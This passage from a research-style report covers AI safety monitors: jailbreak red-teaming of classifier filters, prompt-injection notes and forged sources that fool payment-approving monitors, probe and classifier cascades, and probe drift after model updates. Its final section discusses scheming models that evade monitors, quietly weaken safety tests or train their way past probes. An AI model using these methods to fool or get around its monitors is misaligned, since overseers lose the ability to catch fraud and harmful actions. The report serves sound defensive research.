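| Serious weaknesses | 13 | 2 |
| Serious weaknesses per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had half the rate of serious weaknesses and also refused fewer ordinary requests. But the counts are small. Given how many queries each system received, there would be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses in the exchange classifier even if the two filters were equally strong. A later system, in which a small exchange classifier selects what a larger one checks, had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. When both newer systems are counted together, the chance of finding so few weaknesses if all the systems were equally strong falls to about 8%, though the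 later system's testers had partly different questions and rewards.

The two filters also differed in more than context. The older one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier tests had shown that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. A bigger problem is that the old answer classifier was a smaller model than Haiku. The exchange classifier was therefore more capable, in addition to having the missing context, and it cost about 50% more to run. The experiment can't separate the effect of the added context from the effect of the more capable model.

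Hiding a message from the filter also makes the model perform worse. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The researchers worried about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the score even less.

### Twelve payment monitors on three sources

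Zanolini tested monitors on payments that an AI agent proposed. Each monitor received the user's request, the payment, the agent's justification and one of three sources (the invoice e-mail, the vendor record or the supplier's portal). Zanolini paired each of four small open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters) with each source, which gave twelve monitors. The request named the supplier but not the account or the amount, so a monitor had to find those in its source.

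An attacker could forge a source, plant a note in it, or plant a note in the justification, which all twelve monitors read. Another model wrote many of the notes, rewriting them repeatedly and keeping the most effective versions. An attack counted as fooling a monitor if the monitor misjudged at least half of the test payments.

A monitor can fail by approving a fraudulent payment or by blocking a correct one. A rule for combining the monitors' verdicts is "safe" if it never allows a fraudulent payment and "live" if it never blocks a correct one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a company could refuse every payment to be safe or make every payment to be live.

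Zanolini began with a pre-registered pilot of 2,200 cases, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before querying any model. The pilot used a single list for every group of monitors that an attack had fooled, regardless of how they had failed. Two groups on the list together contained all twelve monitors, so by the standard theory of distributed computing, no rule could be both safe and live.

But both groups had only blocked correct payments, and no attack had made either one approve a fraud. The standard theory assumes that a faulty component can fail in either direction, which wasn't true of these monitors. Zanolini therefore kept two lists, one for each direction of failure, and pre-registered a second study with 6,560 new cases to test the revised theory.

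### When a rule can be both safe and live

For example, suppose four monitors pair each of two models, X and Y, with one of two sources, the invoice or the vendor record. If someone forges a source, both monitors that read it approve a fraudulent payment. A planted note can persuade only one of the models to block a correct payment, but it works on that model whichever source the model is reading.

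| Case | Monitors that approve | Votes | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a forged invoice | X and Y on the invoice | 2 | 1 |
| Correct payment, with a note that persuades Y | X on the invoice, X on the vendor record | 2 | 2 |

The fraud and the correct payment each get two votes, so counting votes can't tell them apart. Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help, because the weights would have to meet two contradictory requirements. To stop frauds, the two monitors that read each source must have a combined weight below the threshold, so all four monitors must total less than twice the threshold. To let correct payments through, the two monitors that run each model must have a combined weight that reaches the threshold, so all four must total at least twice the threshold. A rule that requires approval from at least one monitor on each source gets both cases right.

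Now suppose a better note persuades Y to reject the correct payment on both sources, and X to reject it on the vendor record. Only X on the invoice still approves it. A forged invoice could produce the same verdicts for a fraud, if Y noticed something wrong. A rule that pays on these verdicts isn't safe because it would also pay the fraud, and a rule that refuses isn't live because it would block the correct payment.

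In general, let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that an attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any set that an attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. A rule that is both safe and live exists exactly when

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and R.

Let A be a group of monitors that an attack can make approve a fraud, and R a group that an attack can make block a correct payment. A safe rule refuses every fraud, and a live rule accepts every correct payment, even under attack. If some A and R together include every monitor, no rule can be both safe and live. When R blocks a correct payment, the monitors outside R still approve it, so a live rule has to accept their approval. But those monitors all belong to A, so an attacker can get the same approvals for a fraud, which a safe rule has to refuse. If no A and R together include every monitor, a company can use a rule that is both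 safe and live by paying unless all the approving monitors belong to a single A.

Zanolini credits the condition to earlier work on distributed computing. The study's contribution is to estimate A and R from attacks on AI monitors instead of assuming them.

### What fooled the monitors

Every attack that reliably got fraud approved worked through a source and fooled only monitors that read that source. This pattern accounted for 99.9% of the fraud cases in the second study. Part of the result follows from the design, because a forged invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads it. The result for the justification is more informative, because every monitor read it. No note placed there made its target model approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop the attack.

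The attacker didn't always need to forge the account number. In the pilot, Llama, Qwen and Gemma approved between 33% and 48% of frauds when a notice in the source claimed that the supplier had changed accounts, while Ministral approved only 1%. Here too, the attack affected only the monitors that read the source.

Notes that told monitors to block a payment worked much more widely. The second study tested 38 such notes, each written to target one or two model families. Averaged over the three sources, all 38 made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma, the smallest of the four models. A note's success depended more on how easily the model was misled than on which model the attacker had written it for.

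When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, every note's blocking rate stayed within five percentage points of the error rate without an attack. This shows that the notes had reached the monitors through the justification, but hiding it did not make the models themselves harder to persuade. An attacker could still plant a note in a source, although only readers of that source would see it.

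Zanolini also tested stronger models, without pre-registration. The notes written for the small models had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra and caused Gemini 4 Argon to block only one correct payment. But the open DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked 45% of the correct payments that the justification notes targeted. New notes that DeepSeek wrote specifically for Opus changed none of 640 verdicts.

Opus and Astra gave wrong verdicts whenever someone had forged the source they were reading, and in no other cases. Better models can learn to ignore instructions in a document, but they can't tell that an account number is false if nothing else they see contradicts it.

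Opus also wrongly refused 30% of payments when a correct invoice contained a stray line that looked like a trace of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. An attacker could use such a line to block payments if every source had to approve them, but not if approval from two of three sources were enough.

### Counting sources instead of votes

The second study compared ways of combining the twelve verdicts, using attacks that had played no part in choosing each rule's settings.

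| Rule | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any 5 of 12 | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 | 0.0% | 99.3% |

Most of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so a company would block far fewer correct payments in ordinary business. The comparison between rules is still fair because they were all tested on the same cases. Voting does badly because a forged source can win four votes, and a threshold high enough to stop it also lets a few gullible models block a correct payment.

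The advantage depends on using a mix of monitors. With Opus and Astra, which no note persuaded, ordinary votes such as two out of three worked as well as counting sources. With three DeepSeek monitors, which were all vulnerable to the same persuasion, even the best rules blocked 34.5% of correct payments.

Following criteria set in advance, Zanolini reports a negative result for the study's worst-case test. One note, optimised against Gemma, fooled ten of the twelve monitors into blocking correct payments. The other two, Qwen and Gemma, both read the invoice, but a forged invoice could have made them approve a fraud. No rule for these twelve monitors would therefore be both safe and live against every attack in the study.

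Adding a thirteenth monitor, a simple rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record, solved the problem for the attacks in the study. A note can't change the rule engine's result, so approvals still came from two sources under the attack that had broken the condition. With the rule engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

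A stronger attacker could forge the vendor record and persuade every language model at once. To withstand this, a company would need three rule engines, each checking an independent record, so that two would still approve a correct payment. Zanolini accepts that if all three sources were structured records, the company wouldn't need language models for this task. But someone or something has to read an invoice e-mail, and a rule engine can't judge a contract clause.

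### How many sources are really independent

Two records count as one source if a single break-in can change both. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to count independent sources. For each piece of evidence, the method lists every party that could falsify it without help. The number of independent sources is the size of the smallest group that includes at least one party from every list.

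Suppose two countries put a company on their sanctions lists only because the United Nations has done so. The first listing depends on {country 1, UN} and the second on {country 2, UN}. An attacker who corrupts the UN record can remove both listings, so they count as only one independent source. If a third country listed the company by its own decision, there would be two.

Pandey and colleagues applied an approximate version of this count to 70,966 sanctioned people and organisations. About three quarters depended on one authority, and only 15% had three or more. Even these figures overstate independence, because authorities may share information that the count doesn't capture. The team also examined 450 software packages for evidence of where each came from. No package had three independent witnesses. Although 16% seemed to at first, two of the three witnesses always depended on GitHub,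 the site that hosts the code.

With two sources, a company can detect that one is false but can't tell which. To recover the right value by majority, it needs three sources if one may be forged and five if two may be. If only one source gives a fact and an attacker may control that source, no rule makes it safe to act on the fact. The company then needs a record that the attacker can't reach, such as a list of supplier accounts that staff verified in advance.

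The model that reads the documents can also be a shared source of error. If one model reads them all, a systematic mistake by that model affects every value it extracts. Whether the model reads the documents together matters even more. In tests with five current models, an attacker planted instructions in one of five documents. When the agent read all five at once and acted on its own conclusion, four of the models made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks, and only Claude Opus 4.8 resisted. When the same models read each document separately and a fixed rule combined the values, none of the attacks led to a wrong payment.

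### Sharing the message and separating the evidence

The findings from the chatbot filter and the payment monitors are consistent if we distinguish a message from the evidence for it. A monitor should see the same message as the model but get its evidence from a different source. The message is what the monitor has to interpret, such as an answer or a proposed payment, along with any text needed to understand it. The evidence is what the monitor uses to check whether the message is true.

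The old chatbot filter failed because it couldn't decode the answer, and a separate database wouldn't have helped it do so. Once someone decodes the answer, the harm is clear without any outside record. The payment monitors could read the forged invoice but didn't detect that it was false, and more context from the same e-mail wouldn't have helped them.

In the formula for the conditional miss rate, sharing the message reduces g, the share of the model's failures in which the monitor reads something different. Separate evidence reduces m₂, the monitor's miss rate when it reads the same thing. A designer can do both because they affect different terms.

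An invoice can be evidence of an account number, but it may also contain instructions meant for the agent. A monitor looking for planted instructions has to read the invoice as the agent does, while a monitor checking the account number should use a different source. Anthropic's coding agent divides the work in a similar way. According to Anthropic, a probe scans files and web pages for hostile instructions before the agent reads them, and a separate classifier, which never sees that material, judges the agent's actions.

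Anthropic also tested what that classifier should see. Adding the agent's own prose and the results of its tools made the classifier worse at catching real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs those messages to tell what the user authorised, whereas the agent's explanation mostly adds claims it can't check. Anthropic suggests that leaving out the agent's prose and tool results also helps because a shorter transcript is easier to read.

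Parts of the message can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a monitor that sees only the second agent's conversation would treat all of them as authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still see the user's original request.

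Separate evidence later helped the same classifier. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that the classifier missed, Anthropic gave it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Sending code to a private repository may be routine, for example, while sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added new rules on handling data at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for the whole drop.

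An agent's justification is harder to classify. Zanolini's monitors lost little when they couldn't see it, because a payment's fields are clear without it. But an unusual payment, such as a deposit agreed by telephone, may make no sense without an explanation. A monitor could then use the explanation to find out what to check, and look for the agreement in a record the agent can't edit, but it shouldn't accept the explanation as proof.

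Independent records also can't show that a payment should be made. If a criminal takes over an employee's account and orders a payment to a real supplier, the payee, account and amount may match every record. Zanolini leaves such requests out of the study. Catching them would take evidence of what the company intended, such as a purchase order approved by someone else.

### When there is no independent record

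Much of what AI systems produce can't be checked against anything like the vendor record. This is a problem when a monitor has to assess whether advice is sound. It doesn't matter for some other monitors. A filter for weapon instructions, for example, mainly has to interpret the answer, which it can do without checking whether a particular payment or event is real.

AI judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer to check against, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a paper on grading open-ended answers. Giving judges a reference answer helps, but they may then penalise correct answers that the reference leaves out.

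Consistent scores don't prove that a judge is accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on an AI dental hygiene coach, describes two small judges that gave highly repeatable scores but agreed only weakly with a human panel. It also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge did. Using different models may therefore be more useful for monitoring advice than for monitoring payments, where a company can use different records instead.

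People can disagree widely about open-ended work too. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, found an average gap of 24 points between the highest and lowest marks that human reviewers gave the same solution. Its AI judge agreed fairly well with the reviewers' average. In a formal test against an expert's marks, the judge was good enough to replace a human reviewer for solutions written by people, but not for those written by AI, which are the kind a monitor would judge.

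A developer can still separate the parts of an answer that can be checked against a record from those that can't. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to appeal against a fine. A monitor can check the deadline and the wording of the law in an official source, without using the web page the chatbot relied on. Whether the appeal is worth the trouble can't be settled from a record, so for that question the monitor should see the whole conversation, including what the person said about money and time, and pass important or doubtful cases to a human expert.

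Zanolini's results don't extend to these judgement calls, because the study assumed that every correct monitor would eventually give the same verdict. When competent monitors can reasonably disagree, a monitor may refuse because it judges the case differently, not because an attack succeeded. The theory then needs a stricter condition, which the study didn't test.

Research code falls between payments and advice, because a company can create new evidence about it. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy by two points, and supplies the code, a log of the run and passing tests. Pandey and colleagues would count these as one source rather than three, because the agent produced them all.

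Rerunning the code on a machine that the agent can't control would expose an invented log. It wouldn't expose an honest mistake in the code, such as letting test questions leak into the training data, because the second run would repeat the mistake. To catch that, someone would have to test the model on data that the agent never had.

None of these studies measured how well such checks work on research code. Zanolini proposes testing the source-counting rule on code changes, with tests and a specification as the sources. Those sources would be independent only if the agent hadn't written either of them and couldn't edit them.

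Repeating experiments can also be expensive, so a company could repeat only a random tenth of them, chosen after the agent reports its results. If the agent had invented 20 results, and repeating an experiment always exposed an invented result, the company would catch at least one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But it would miss a single invented result 90% of the time, so it should always repeat an experiment before basing an important decision on it.

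## Combining a monitor inside the model with one outside it

A filter for weapon instructions has no vendor record to check, but its designers can get a second opinion by combining a probe with an external classifier. The encoded-text experiment showed what the probe can add, and tests of the combination also show what the classifier adds.

### From activations to a score

A probe that follows a conversation live computes a score at every token. Suppose a model's activations at one token are just three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a constant b = −0.5. Then

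w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.

This number is the logit, and σ converts it into a score of 0.73. Real probes have thousands of weights or more. Cunningham and colleagues' probe for Claude Sonnet 4, from the same study as the exchange classifier, joins the activations from every layer into one long list.

A single odd word can produce a high logit in a harmless text, so training averages the logits over 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 12 and the other fifteen have −4, the average is −3 and the score is 0.05. If all sixteen have a logit of 2, the score is 0.88. In deployment the probe uses a running average, which requires storing only one number.

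Another difficulty is that each conversation has only one training label, although a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If two conversations open with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest logits. The probe then incurs little penalty for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. Probes trained without the averaging and the weighting let the most attacks through.

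### How a cascade uses the score

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks every input and passes some to a monitor that uses more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini, the first monitor is a probe with two thresholds. The system clears an input if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

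Anthropic's cascade has one threshold for the probe, which can clear an exchange or escalate it but can't block it alone. For escalated exchanges, the system computes

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final logit is 1.2. With a threshold of 0, the system would block an exchange that the classifier alone would have cleared.

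A cascade can be more accurate than its most compute-intensive monitor alone, while using less compute. Suppose a probe misses 2% of harmful requests and escalates 5% of harmless ones. The classifier alone decides the escalated cases, and its errors are independent of the probe's. At its usual threshold, the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it misses 2% and flags 10%.

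| System | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, usual threshold | 10% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Cascade, usual threshold | 11.8% | 0.025% | 5% |
| Cascade, lower threshold | 4% | 0.5% | 5% |

The cascade removes nearly all the false alarms, because it blocks a harmless request only if both monitors flag it. The designer can then make the classifier more sensitive and catch more harmful requests at the original false alarm rate. But the cascade also misses any harmful request that either monitor misses. The ideal monitors for this kind of cascade therefore flag different harmless requests but miss the same harmful ones. The reverse is true when one alarm is enough to block a request.

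Cunningham and colleagues saw the benefit in their earlier study of monitors that use little compute. Some cascades slightly outperformed their strongest classifier, even without averaging the scores, and the researchers attributed this to uncorrelated errors. They also warned that the gain might not hold against real attackers, because nothing the first monitor clears reaches the second.

### Anthropic's combined filter

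Cunningham and colleagues first tested the parts of the later system on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to jailbreak a model. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat one about a third the size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

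Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone. It also beat averaging the two external classifiers, although that pair costs more to run. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other. All three monitors learned from the same distribution of examples, so different training data can't easily explain the lower correlation.

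The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which normally makes a result look better than it is. Here it matters little, because equal weights did almost as well. A more serious problem is that the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than those used for the two classifiers. Combining the Haiku classifier with an external classifier of Sonnet's size might have helped just as much, though it would have taken far more compute. The test therefore shows that a probe can add different errors with very little compute, but not that its errors differ because it is inside the model.

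The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the probe, which escalates suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. Anthropic evaluated the system for a month on real traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which measures what a system would flag without relying on it to protect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and roughly one in 110 of those exchanges was flagged. The full system therefore flagged 0.05% of traffic, slightly more than the exchange classifier's 0.038%. The full system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, which reads everything, and an eighth of that of an earlier cascade of two external classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

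Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight weapons questions. The rate of serious weaknesses per attempt was the lowest for any of Anthropic's filters, compared with seven in 795,000 queries to the previous two. But the numbers are too small to establish an improvement. If all three systems were equally strong, there would still be about a 50% chance that no more than one of the eight weaknesses was found in the newest.

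The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness. But the trial fills a gap in the earlier probe results, because its testers attacked a system that contained a probe.

### Why a weaker monitor can help

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

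They then sent the conversations with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. This combination beat either one alone for every language model except the strongest. Even a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, which was worse than the probe, improved the result, so it must have been right in some cases where the probe was wrong.

The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to act as a monitor. Adding the probe did not raise its best performance, though the combination reached a comparable level with a fraction of the compute. A mathematical point in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) may explain why the best performance did not improve. A model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about a request that the full input lacks. A sufficiently capable outside monitor that reads the full input could, in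 principle, work out everything the probe uses.

Anthropic, by contrast, writes that the probe appears to detect things the classifier can't. Both claims can be true, because the information a monitor can use depends on its abilities. A small classifier may be unable to work out something that a larger model has already computed and a probe can extract with one multiplication. The probe's advantage should then shrink as the outside classifier approaches the model in ability, which would explain why the probe helped small monitors more than it helped the same Llama model.

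A monitor that combines activations and text can still miss many bad cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms low. Gao tested such monitors on two benchmarks. They ranked a bad case above a good one 96% of the time on the first benchmark and 94% on the second, but caught only 64% and 72% of bad cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

### Long inputs and disguised requests in Gemini

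The simplest probes average over all tokens, which makes them unreliable on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens has an average logit of 5, and the surrounding 899,900 tokens of ordinary code average −1. The mean for the whole input is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

Kramár and colleagues found this weakness when they hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long inputs. A probe that took a plain mean over all tokens missed 99.1% of the requests. A standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9%. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless inputs, even though they had trained it only on short inputs.

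A design that picked out individual high-scoring tokens missed 0.4% but flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs, because longer texts contain more stray high scores. Training the attention probe directly on long inputs also solved the problem but was 22 times more expensive.

The selected probe missed fewer attacks than the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in two of these tests and more in a third.

| Attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
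|---|---|---|
| Hidden in a long input | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by another model as part of a narrative | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The last row comes from a test of automated attackers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A cascade that called Flash on about 8% of inputs had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also write that such a cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone. But the error they plot combines misses and false alarms, and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so the improvement could come mostly from fewer false alarms. The error bars also overlap for most settings. The cost saving is far too large for this uncertainty to matter,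 but testing the claim about misses would require measuring them separately.

Newer results don't settle which monitor should make the final decision. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' work. In long sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. On isolated requests at the strictest setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. The probe had specialised training and Kimi had only a prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about inside and outside monitors in general. Still, a company may want to trust the probe more in long sessions and the language model more on single questions.

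### Misreadings that a probe inherits

McKenzie and colleagues also hand-wrote about 100 difficult prompts to find their probe's weaknesses. Jokes sometimes lowered its score on high-stakes requests. The researchers suggest that the underlying model may have misread the user's intent, in which case the probe would have repeated the model's mistake.

Other errors probably came from the probe's own readout. In one request about a signal jammer, the warning was present in the model's activations, and the probe rated the word "jammer" as high-stakes. But it gave more weight to words about research purposes, so the final score was low. The probe also flagged a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit because it contained the word "emergency".

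To find out which repair is needed, a developer could train a new probe on many joking requests. If it works on jokes outside its training data, the problem was in the old readout. If no probe works, the model's representation probably lacks the information, and an external classifier built on a different model is more likely to work.

In a cascade, that classifier runs only if the probe escalates the request. Requests that the model misreads as harmless are the most likely to get a low probe score, so the cascade tends not to send the classifier some of the cases where a separate reading would help most. Running the classifier on every request would avoid this, but would use most of the compute that the cascade saves.

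Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The retokenization attack is a counterexample, because it also misled a probe it hadn't targeted. But that probe read only a single point, so a probe that combines every layer may well be harder to fool.

A probe inside the model may correctly detect a feature of the input without predicting what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Probes distinguished the altered problems from clean ones almost perfectly, with ranking scores above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which errors would lead the model to a wrong final answer. Similarly, a probe may detect that a request is harmful without predicting whether the model will comply. An external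 classifier can read the answer and check directly whether the model complied.

### When an update changes the model

A probe is trained on activations from one version of a model, and further training can change those activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating two open models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the ranking score by at least 0.05 in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most, and probes for harmful requests degraded more than probes related to refusal.

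*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. A model still in training changes faster. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the probes' performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

The information that probes read usually survives fine-tuning. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance. Another repair, which needs fewer resources, uses unlabelled text to learn how the new activations correspond to the old ones. It fixed all 111 failed probes Duan tried it on.

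If a model update raises all of the monitor's scores by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but more harmless requests cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and tested them after 16 public model updates. In 11 of 18 tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no ranking score in the 18 tests changed by more than 0.0058.

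In a cascade, such a rise in the false alarm rate would send up to fifteen times as many harmless requests to the compute-heavy classifier. A fall is more dangerous because the system may clear harmful requests that it used to escalate, with no extra alarms to reveal the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target without new labels, provided nobody had tampered with the prompts. Realigning the activations wasn't enough. One common method left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

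An external classifier keeps the same threshold and reads text the same way when the main model changes. But the updated model may be able to read text that the old one couldn't, so the company needs to recalibrate the probe and also check whether the classifier can read that text.

### What the probe's examples cover

A model may understand an input well even though its probe has never learned to detect harm in that kind of input. This happened with new encodings when probes had been trained only on plain text.

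Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how far training on one kind of conversation carries over to others. Probes learned each kind quickly, gaining half of the possible improvement from a median of 7 to 17 examples of the right kind. But how well the training carried over depended heavily on the kind of conversation they were tested on. The table gives the ranking scores of probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on others.

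| Target | Conversations written by AI | Conversations from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies that could injure someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that don't follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A developer can write examples of a few kinds of high-stakes situations and expect reasonable results on the rest. But examples of one kind of instruction-following failure help little with other kinds, even if the developer writes more of them.

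A probe can also learn the wrong pattern from its examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes meant to detect hostile instructions planted in the material an agent reads. The probes could pass the usual test by tracking how far the conversation had gone and how much text the agent had just read. Training on harmless look-alikes and clean runs of the same tasks removed most of their reliance on these cues in familiar applications. In new applications, false alarms stayed lower, but how well the probes detected injections depended on the model and the threshold.

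A probe inside the model and a classifier outside it may have the same gaps if they are trained on the same examples. Anthropic trained its probe and its classifiers on similar synthetic data, so they could all miss the same kind of request, even though the correlation between their scores is low. To protect against that, the developer has to vary the training examples as well as use monitors both inside and outside the model.

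### Misuse by users and a model that turns against its overseers

The main tests of these combinations involve people trying to misuse a model. In these tests, the model may comply with a harmful request, but it doesn't try to hide anything from the monitor. Alfano and colleagues describe whether the combinations can resist a model that deliberately evades monitoring as a separate question, which their experiments don't address.

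The two threats may show different signs. A request for weapon instructions is plainly harmful, but an agent that quietly weakens a safety test may never receive a harmful request, and each of its steps may look like routine programming. A probe trained on weapons or cyberattacks has learned nothing about such cases. The closest evidence is a study of deception by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Shire and Kim cite, in which a probe set for 1% false alarms missed 4% of deceptive answers in one dataset.

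Training can also undermine a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model trained against a fixed probe can stop triggering it while still producing harmful text.

A linear probe and an external classifier would have different weaknesses against a scheming model. The probe is too simple to have goals, but it depends on the activations of the model it monitors. The classifier reads the text independently, but Anthropic fine-tuned its classifier from another Claude model, so it might share the monitored model's hidden goal.
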